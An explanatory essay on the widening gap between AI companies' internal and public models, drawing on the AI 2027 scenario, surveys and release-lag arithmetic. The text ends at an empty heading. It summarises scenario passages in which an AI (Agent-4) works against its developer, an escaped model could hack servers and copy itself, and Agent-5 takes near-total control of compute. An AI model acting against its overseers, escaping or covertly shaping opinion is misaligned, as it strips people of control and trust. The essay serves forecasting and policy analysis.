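# Scenario forecasts of a widening gap between internal and public AI capability

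## What is the gap between internal and public AI, and how is it measured?

AI companies use their models before they sell them, so a company's own engineers may have a stronger model than any customer can get. This difference in ability is the gap between internal and public AI. It plays a large part in some scenario forecasts, which are narratives, with dates, of how AI might develop over the coming years. In the best known, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, a fictional company named OpenBrain keeps its strongest research systems to itself and sells smaller or older ones.

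Outsiders judge AI mostly by the models they can try, so a wide gap would leave customers and most officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do. It might also help the company that has it make faster progress, because AI models now do part of the work of building better ones. Companies hold models back because the models could be dangerous, for example by helping with cyberattacks, or because keeping them private gives an advantage over competitors. Outsiders who know only that a model is unreleased cannot tell which reason applies.

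### From training to release

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

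Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that made it. It can start before training ends, with snapshots, which are copies saved partway through training. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. During late-stage training, the company gave staff several snapshots "for provisional internal use and evaluation", and more people used them as time went on. Internal uses range from legal and personnel work to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and planning that produce better AI systems. This research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. A company's research compute is the share that goes to experiments, training and internal AI workers rather than to serving customers.

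Some models then get a limited release to selected customers or government bodies. A public release makes the model available to any paying or free user through an app, through a programming interface that other software can call, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies are not obliged to complete this sequence, and Pistillo notes that a model may stay internal permanently.

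Even a company that wants to release everything will have some gap between its internal and public AI. Its engineers can work with an unfinished version of a model that fails in odd ways, and report the failures to colleagues. Before selling that model to millions of people, the company has to test for misuse, fix the worst behaviour and find chips to run the service. It already uses the model internally during this time, and it has usually begun training the next one by the time the public version goes on sale.

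A law could give the public access to a new model before, rather than after, its developer uses it for AI research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a fixed waiting period after training, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Amodei's version doesn't guarantee public access, since a company could observe the waiting period without releasing the model.

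### Lag and gap

The capability gap is how much more capable a company's best internal model is than its best public one. It differs from the release lag, which is the calendar time between a model's first internal use and its public release. The two rise and fall together only while the pace of progress stays the same.

Let L be the release lag in months. Let m be the overall pace of progress, counted in months of ordinary progress per calendar month, where "ordinary" means the pace before AI contributed much to AI research. The model on sale today was the company's best model L months ago. Since then the company has gained m months of ordinary progress in every calendar month, so

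capability gap ≈ m × L.

If a company releases each model three months after first using it internally, the public's lag in progress depends on m, the speed of AI progress relative to the ordinary rate. The public is three months of ordinary progress behind at m = 1, six months at m = 2 and fifteen months at m = 5. To keep the gap at three months of progress when m = 5, the company would have to release each model within about 18 days of first using it.

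A company can therefore release its models sooner than it used to and still leave the public further behind. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, which is a gap of six months at an ordinary pace of progress. If the lag were three months and progress were five times as fast, the gap would be fifteen months. There is already some evidence for a doubled pace. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026).

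The formula is an approximation that depends on three simplifications. It treats the pace as steady over the lag. If the pace rises from one to two to three in successive months, the gap is the sum, six months, but multiplying the final pace by the lag gives nine. It also treats progress as smooth, whereas companies release models in steps, so the real gap shrinks on release day and grows until the next release. Finally, it assumes that the company eventually sells the same model it has been using internally.

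People inside the companies sometimes describe the advantage in work done rather than days elapsed. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a September 5, 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that productivity had jumped enough to bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression of one team's output, and the post includes neither the release lag nor a measure of how much better Astra was than the models customers had at the time. But it shows why the release lag in days can understate the value of early access.

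### The progress multiplier

How large m becomes depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which *AI 2027* expresses as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives a stricter definition. It compares the leading project with AI tools to the same project without any AI newer than 2024, with no significant increase in computing power in either case. If the project would need N weeks without the newer AI to match one week of progress with it, the multiplier is N.

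Because the definition includes everything that slows research down, such as waiting for experiments to run, the multiplier is far below the speed-up on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the best human programmer's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, would make coding about 100 times faster. They still put the overall multiplier at only 5, because experiments would take as long as before and people would still have to decide what to try next. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

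The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, so a tenfold multiplier does not make AI as a whole improve ten times faster.

The arithmetic is clearest with "effective compute", a measure that METR (2025) uses to combine the two sources. It asks how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a later model with the algorithms of an earlier date. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms reached the same performance at half the cost, effective compute rose fourfold. The two factors multiply, so their doublings add. Suppose that in some ordinary stretch of time each factor doubles once, which makes two doublings. With a multiplier of ten, algorithms supply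 ten doublings in that time while computing power still supplies one. Eleven doublings in place of two is a speed-up of 5.5, which *AI 2027* gives as about fivefold. In general, with s for the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms and p for the multiplier,

m = s × p + (1 − s).

The result is sensitive to s, for which *AI 2027* gives only a rough figure. The table compares the *AI 2027* assumption with an illustrative share of 80 percent. The gaps assume a three-month lag and are measured in months of ordinary progress.

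| Progress multiplier | Pace m if s = 50% | Gap | Pace m if s = 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 24.6 |

High multipliers may not last. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before research hit diminishing returns and physical limits. AI systems would therefore reach in 18 to 37 days the same limits that human researchers would reach in five to ten years. If that happened within a three-month lag, the formula would badly overstate the gap, because the internal model would stop improving and later releases would catch up with it.

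### Smaller models and distillation

A company that keeps its best model for internal use can still sell a trailing model, which is a smaller, cheaper or older one. An older model is last year's best, but a smaller one takes extra work to make. A common method is distillation, in which the developer trains a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer runs the large model on many questions and tasks and records the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. It then discards the bad answers and trains the small model to reproduce the rest. The small model doesn't have to find the solutions itself, and it costs less to run because it has fewer weights.

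In *AI 2027*, distillation also helps improve the strongest model. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, use tools or consult copies of itself, which produces better answers but takes much more compute. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and with less compute, and repeats the process with the improved model.

Rivals can also distill a stronger model if they have access to it. Fast Company Middle East reports Google's complaint that companies send its models huge numbers of prompts and train cheaper clones on the responses. One actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times. Keeping a model internal prevents this, which gives companies a commercial reason for secrecy, separate from any danger the model poses.

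Distillation also makes the lag a less reliable guide to the size of the gap. A company could distill its newest internal system and sell the smaller model within weeks, so the product would look up to date. In *AI 2027*, the public gets Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than the internal Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much. The gap for customers of such a product includes the capability lost in distillation as well as any gap produced by the delay.

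### Problems of measurement

The release lag is hard to calculate because companies seldom publish the date on which it starts. That date could be the end of pretraining, the day staff first used a snapshot of the model, or the day by which most of the company had switched to it. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The company had released one version of that model in June 2024 and another in October, so the training came two to five months before release if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

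The end date also depends on definitions. If a company gives a model to fifty firms in April and to everyone in August, the lag ends in April for those firms and in August for the public. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external deployment only, so the government never hears about the systems that OpenBrain's staff use every day.

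Continuous training makes the gap even harder to measure. *AI 2027* calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer even for Agent-1, an early model in the scenario, because the developer keeps updating it. Its successor, Agent-2, gets new weights every day. Since such models have no completion date, an outsider could at best establish how old the public snapshot is, and would still not know how much the internal version had changed since.

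Measuring the gap by ability avoids the problem of dates but requires results from the same test for both models, and outsiders can usually test only the models they have access to. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is a good example of measurement where access exists. It compares models with downloadable weights against models that companies keep on their own servers, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From January 2026 the open models were on average four months behind, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can therefore be expressed in time or in ability, at roughly two points a month. If the closed models began to improve twice as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the difference would grow to about 16 points. The comparison includes only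 models with public benchmark results, so it leaves out unreleased models, and the open models may be more than four months behind the best systems in existence.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. A gap measured in points is therefore open to dispute, because a small step on a benchmark could be a large change in what a model can do, or the reverse. Measuring the gap in months helps with part of this problem. Finding that an open model reached in May what the best closed model reached in January requires only a ranking, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. Gaps given in months of ordinary progress are harder to defend. Anyone who puts an internal model fifteen months ahead has to extend the ordinary trend fifteen months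 past the public models, and the result depends on the scale used, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

Companies could publish their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and needs no outside test. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of this loss, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they write code or run experiments, the abilities that matter most for automated AI research.

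A single score can also fail to show which tasks the gap affects. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to be good at many things but great at AI research. A company that did the same might have an internal model far ahead of its product at designing experiments but barely ahead at drafting letters, and a benchmark built around customers' tasks would show almost no gap. The gap also depends on computing power. A company can let its own researchers run a model for hours on one problem, or run many copies at once, while customers get the same model with tight limits on computing power.

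AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are relevant to the pace m, but none of them compares the best internal model with the best public one. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR has already worked with Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

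## What does AI 2027 say will happen to the gap?

In *AI 2027*, the gap between OpenBrain's internal and public models starts to grow in early 2026. Releases narrow it for a while, but in October 2027 the public learns about the company's best model only through a leak to the *New York Times*. *AI 2027* also gives figures for research speed and computing power at most points in the story, which readers can use to estimate how far behind the public is and why.

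### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 appeared on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter AI scenario in 2021, Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next. After reaching an ending, it discarded the story and started again. It drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played run-throughs of a crisis) and feedback from over 100 people.

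A story with this much detail will be wrong in places. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to give its most likely answer on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely.

In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027, the year in the title, had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still put more than half of the probability on later years combined. Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028.

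AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecast through the end of 2026 than in what follows. Up to that point, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI has a large effect on its own development in the scenario, and events could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than described.

### The models, up to October 2027

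In late 2025, OpenBrain sells Agent-0 and has a newer model, Agent-1, for internal use. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Several competing models, including one with downloadable weights, now match or surpass Agent-0, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1. In late 2026, when rivals again seem to be catching up, it also releases Agent-1-mini, which is easier to adapt to particular uses and ten times cheaper.

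In AI 2027, the gap opens in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help produce Agent-3, a superhuman coder, by March. In May, OpenBrain is selling neither model and has no near-term plans to do so. It releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July, but the gap widens again in September with Agent-4, a single copy of which is better at AI research than any human. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that the model is working against the company.

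| Date | Best internal model | Best public OpenBrain model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | Later versions of Agent-1 | Agent-1, with Agent-1-mini as a cheaper option | About 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 |
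| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 70 |

In AI 2027, some people outside OpenBrain know more about its models than its customers do. About 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 American officials and the Chinese spies who help to steal Agent-2's weights in February know the model's full capabilities. The President sees an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3 in August, and after the leak foreign governments realise that the US government had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models.

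### The two endings

After the leak, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The authors first wrote the ending in which the committee votes to continue, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then added an ending in which the committee votes to slow down, to show how things might go well.

If the race continues, OpenBrain's staff start using Agent-5 in November 2027. In December, powerful politicians and military leaders can pay a high price to talk to it, and a wider group in government, media and business can buy software and smaller AIs it has designed. The public gets Agent-5 by mid-2028, seven or eight months after its first internal use, once a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would refuse malicious requests. The gap then closes, but Agent-5 already has almost complete control of OpenBrain's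 computing power, and the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations.

If the committee slows down, the gap at first narrows without any release, because OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, its best model. It then trains Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but whose multiplier is 20 instead of 70. By January 2028 Safer-2 has regained the level Agent-4 had reached in October, and by April the company has Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human in every field. The public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 in May, so customers receive a trailing model even in this more hopeful ending. In a footnote to November 2027, *AI 2027* also notes that consumers don't yet have access to the most powerful systems.

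### When OpenBrain releases a model

OpenBrain releases Agent-1, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini when competitors have caught up with its public product or seem about to. AI 2027 never states this as a rule, but it fits every release in the scenario before the October vote. A larger internal lead doesn't prompt a release. Between January and March 2027, OpenBrain finishes two generations of better models but leaves its product range unchanged because nobody else sells anything comparable.

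Under this rule, competitors largely determine how good the public's AI is. OpenBrain has to sell something better than their models, and it can keep anything beyond that to itself. The gap therefore depends on how far OpenBrain is ahead of its rivals. AI 2027 puts them three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. That six-month lag is a large difference in capability, because by then OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is running at more than ten times the human rate.

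Lifland told AXRP that an internal lead of at least a few months was "a big thing" in the scenario, and that a closer race would make a small gap more likely. In the scenario, the race isn't close enough to keep the gap small, partly because the closest competitor does not force OpenBrain to release its models. DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the stolen Agent-2, is only two months behind in August 2027, but the releases that prompt OpenBrain to act in July come from American companies that are further behind.

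The rule no longer holds after October. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This leaves no American rival that could force a release. The President announces the release of the smaller Safer-4, which has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. In the race ending, Agent-5's public release follows a safety case. In both endings, customers depend on decisions by the company and the government and have no competing product to turn to.

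### The stated reason and the real one

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. The danger is real within the story, since the safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes the decision, and adds in parentheses that the company actually wants to focus on internal research.

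A footnote in *AI 2027* gives two more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so OpenBrain sees no particular reason to turn the current version into a product. Companies also often need a few months between internal results and a release, partly for safety testing. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, attributes the delayed releases of 2027 to the boost that the new models give to internal research, and does not mention danger.

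The July release is the best test of how much danger matters to OpenBrain. A week beforehand, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and the model then gives amateurs what look like effective instructions for making one. OpenBrain sells the model anyway, relying on its strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and on keeping the weights on its own servers, where customers can't retrain them. Agent-2's risks involved escape and hacking, so the two decisions aren't perfectly comparable. Still, since OpenBrain is willing to sell Agent-3-mini with these safeguards, it would probably have found a way to sell Agent-2 if a rival had been close behind.

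The two motives also become harder to separate over time. Because OpenBrain expects to keep Agent-3 in-house, it puts less effort into defences against misuse by customers. The model is then less safe to sell than it could have been, so the company's decision to withhold it for the sake of research creates a genuine safety reason to keep withholding it.

AI 2027 dates the start of the gap to early 2026. Safety researchers had long regarded automated AI research as a dangerous capability, mainly because a company using it internally could move too fast for people to follow. In the scenario, OpenBrain instead cites its models' research ability as a reason not to inform the public. Because research is also what the models do best, people outside the company don't see the area in which AI is advancing most.

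### Where the computing power goes

Serving large models to customers uses chips, which gives OpenBrain another reason to keep them internal. In June 2027 it devotes 6 percent of its computing power to running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent to experiments. The copies write and test code, run huge numbers of small experiments and report the results to human researchers, most of whom can no longer contribute much. More copies would help little, because OpenBrain already has plenty of coding labour but is short of chips for testing ideas.

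Dean gives a breakdown for the whole period. The totals are in millions of H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the figures in the last column apply if the race continues.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
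| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in millions | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Customers' share of OpenBrain's compute falls by more than half between 2026 and the end of 2027, but the amount they get grows for most of that time. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for customers in 2026 and 2.2 million in the third quarter of 2027, before a small drop to about 2 million. Compute for experiments and AI researchers together rises from 0.4 million to more than 6 million. OpenBrain can therefore serve a growing business while most of its new chips go to internal work. Agent-3-mini fits this plan, because OpenBrain distils it from Agent-3 so that customers' use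 won't hold up internal work.

Dean calls the breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast, but it did shape the scenario. Lifland said the team did much of the computing forecast early and used its results in the scenario, while the forecasts of timing and research speed came later and mostly explained choices the team had already made.

The finances are less clear. On its main page, *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and computing costs of $40 billion, a shortfall of $5 billion before salaries and other expenses. Dean gives the same costs but revenue of $45 billion, enough to cover them. For 2027, Dean projects revenue of $140 billion and computing costs of $100 billion. Revenue would triple while the average number of chips serving customers grew by only about 60 percent, so revenue per chip would have to nearly double. The scenario depends on customers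 paying this much for models that trail OpenBrain's internal ones, and it is uncertain whether they would.

### Longer lags or faster progress?

In AI 2027, the gap (gap ≈ m × L) widens for two reasons. OpenBrain takes longer to release its models, which raises the lag L, and AI speeds up the company's research, which raises the overall pace m.

Just before Agent-1's release in early 2026, customers have Agent-0. OpenBrain finished training Agent-1 in late 2025, so a lag of three months is a reasonable reading, although Dean's training dates would make it shorter. If algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as usual, and progress comes equally from algorithms and computing power, as the scenario assumes, then overall progress is 1.25 times as fast as usual. The three-month lag is then a gap of 3.75 months of ordinary progress.

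At the end of June 2027, just before Agent-3-mini, customers have Agent-1, which Agent-2 had replaced as the best internal model by about the start of January. The lag is six months. Since the multiplier rises from 3 to 10 over this time, the pace of each month has to be added up separately. The story gives no multipliers for April and May, but if they were 6 and 8, the total is

2 + 2 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 + 5.5 = 20 months of ordinary progress.

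The gap has grown by a factor of 5.3. The lag doubled, and the average pace rose by a factor of 2.7, from 1.25 to 3.3. The longer lag alone would have widened the gap to 7.5 months, and the faster pace alone would have widened it to 10, so faster progress explains somewhat more of the widening than slower releases do.

This assumes that OpenBrain kept updating the public Agent-1 through 2026 to match its internal version. AI 2027 predicts more frequent releases than it describes, leaving out the smaller ones. If customers in June 2027 still had the Agent-1 of March 2026, the lag would be about 16 months and the gap about 34, and slower releases would be the main cause.

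By the start of October, Agent-3-mini has been on sale for about three months. If one generously treats the small model as equal to the Agent-3 of July, the public is about three months behind, the same lag as in early 2026. But progress is now much faster, with multipliers of roughly 17 in July, 25 in August and 50 in September, so the gap comes to about 48 months of ordinary progress, nearly thirteen times what it was in early 2026.

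These totals depend on what "ordinary progress" means. Lifland told AXRP that the team's original timelines model mistakenly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast as before. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by 2027 people alone might be progressing much more slowly than in 2024. The multiplier compares OpenBrain with people working *from the same point*, so the 20 and 48 months are best read as the time human researchers would need to cover the same ground. Both gaps would be smaller if measured against the pace of 2024.

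AI 2027's forecast is least certain for the months when progress is fastest. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, is April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The scenario's race ending reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

They have since lowered their estimates for the earlier months too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because they now expect AI to speed up research less before then. In the interview, published in August 2026, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's median for AGI as about 2030, with a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In a 2026 review of its predictions, the AI Futures Project judged that events were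 moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. A smaller speed-up makes the gap much narrower. If the multiplier had stayed at 2 for the first half of 2027, the same six-month lag would have left the public 9 months of ordinary progress behind instead of 20.

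## Who else expects the gap to widen, and who does not?

By late 2025, many AI researchers expected companies to keep their strongest research systems internal, as *AI 2027* describes, though they disagreed about for how long. Some had read the scenario before giving an opinion, so not all of their forecasts are independent support for it. Other researchers thought AI companies needed revenue too badly to withhold their best products.

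### What 25 researchers expected

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. About one in seven of the 182 people they invited took part. They found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large AI conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts and earlier participants, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

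Seven of the 25 worked for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had previously worked at a similar company. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The interviewer asked participants whether, if AI could significantly speed up AI research, its developers would deploy it or keep it internal. Participants generally took "internal" to mean that the public and paying customers would have no access, though government agencies might.

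Field read the transcripts and, working alone, grouped the recurring arguments into themes, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. To classify each participant's overall position, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to choose between four categories: no clear position, expects internal deployment, uncertain or conditional, and expects public deployment. Claude also had to supply quotations and note whether the participant had stated the position or only implied it.

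Of the twenty participants who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave conditional answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company.

According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". The authors don't explain this higher figure. The classification above gives at most 16, counting all six conditional answers as internal. The 17 must therefore include at least one person who, in that classification, either expected public deployment or had no clear position.

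The two figures probably measure different things. The figure of 17 concerns a trend, covers coding as well as research ability, and includes systems that governments keep for themselves. Someone who expects companies to sell weakened versions of their best models could be among the 17 and still give a conditional answer about deployment. Participant 18, a PhD student, described such an arrangement, in which a company would train a large model, keep it because it was uneconomical to sell and rivals might distil it, and distil cheaper models from it for customers.

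The figure of 10 in 20 is safer to cite because the authors explain how they got it. But the figure of 17 may be more relevant to the capability gap, which can widen while a company still sells models.

Both numbers are too small for a precise estimate of what AI researchers believe. If the 20 had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share expecting internal deployment would run from about 27 to 73 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the team looked for people who had already thought about self-improving AI and most of the people it invited did not take part.

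### Their reasons

Field and colleagues counted the interviews in which each argument came up. A participant could give several arguments, including some on both sides.

| For keeping models internal | Interviews | For releasing them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
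| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised uses by customers | 4 |
| | | Secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

Participants raised arguments for release 30 times and arguments against it 28 times, but ten expected internal deployment and only four expected public release. Ten participants mentioned financial pressure, so at least six of them did not predict release.

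Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, illustrated the argument about computing power by saying that $100,000 of it might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. On those figures, a company would prefer to use the computing power itself unless customers paid a great deal for it.

Government intervention would not always help the public. One participant thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Others imagined rules that would give government agencies access, so officials might see the best models while customers still could not.

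### How long would the models stay inside?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and the core researchers to move to a secure location. He also wanted companies to protect their model weights and algorithms as national secrets. In this scenario, the best systems stay internal for national security reasons, and the government influences when others get access more than the market does.

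Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models to fall behind as companies guarded their methods more closely. This has not happened so far. Edwards and Emberson found in 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed models with public test results.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that companies would probably use a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, only internally, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". Using such a system internally might give a company with a few hundred AI researchers the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers, and the income from selling access could look small by comparison. Withholding the system would also stop competitors from using it to catch up.

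Stix and colleagues' most extreme example is Safe Superintelligence, which has announced plans to make superintelligence its only product. They infer that the company would very likely keep every earlier system internal permanently, even one that people might regard as AGI.

They also say that AI companies' employees may be able to get more out of a model than customers can, even after its public release, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do. The companies' researchers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, while customers get versions with extra training to refuse harmful requests.

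Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public information about internal deployment. Their main evidence that the trend had already begun was a few past delays, such as the six months before GPT-4's release. Those delays show that companies sometimes use models for months before selling them, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would withhold one permanently.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Acharya and Delaney, is more cautious. They write that companies keep the major models internal for months before release, and they approve of this because it allows time for safety testing and refinement. But they warn that the gap "could widen" as AI gets better at research, and that companies may never release some important systems. They don't say when this might happen or how long the lag might become.

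One of their examples shows that an internal model need not be more advanced than a public one. Google trained an internal coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", on its proprietary data. A tool like this could stay internal permanently because it fits one company's code, even if its general abilities were no better than the public Gemini's. Outsiders who measured the capability gap by counting unreleased models would then overestimate it.

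Acharya and Delaney also suggest treating the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms could use new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers got similar tools. This early access would narrow the gap for defenders while the public waited.

### A plan to narrow the gap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), treats the gap as something for governments to control. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, so its account of the gap after the two governments act is not a prediction of what companies will do.

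Its near-term policies include limiting the gap between the AI that companies' employees can use and the AI available to everyone else. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, names this as one of two elements its author likes. But the review also quotes a rule from later in the scenario that the AIs an international consortium releases to the public "should be bad at AI research".

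The two policies are easier to reconcile if the gap is measured separately for each kind of task. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and that everyone in the world could use the resulting models. The public could therefore have models that are excellent at medicine or law but still weak at AI research. Under the scenario, outsiders could also buy computing time in monitored research centres and work there with the same access as company researchers.

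In *AI 2027*, the gap is also widest in AI research, but OpenBrain chooses to withhold its models and tells the public little about them. In *AI 2040*, governments restrict the most dangerous uses to monitored data centres and make most of the research public, so the same gap between internal and public models would give a company much less of a secret advantage.

Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, do not assume that companies withhold their best models. They differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or gradually, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In one passage, major companies continue to release advanced models. CFG treats the speed of research and the number of competitors as separate questions, which allows for a future in which AI improves quickly but competition keeps good models on sale.

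### Why the gap might stay small

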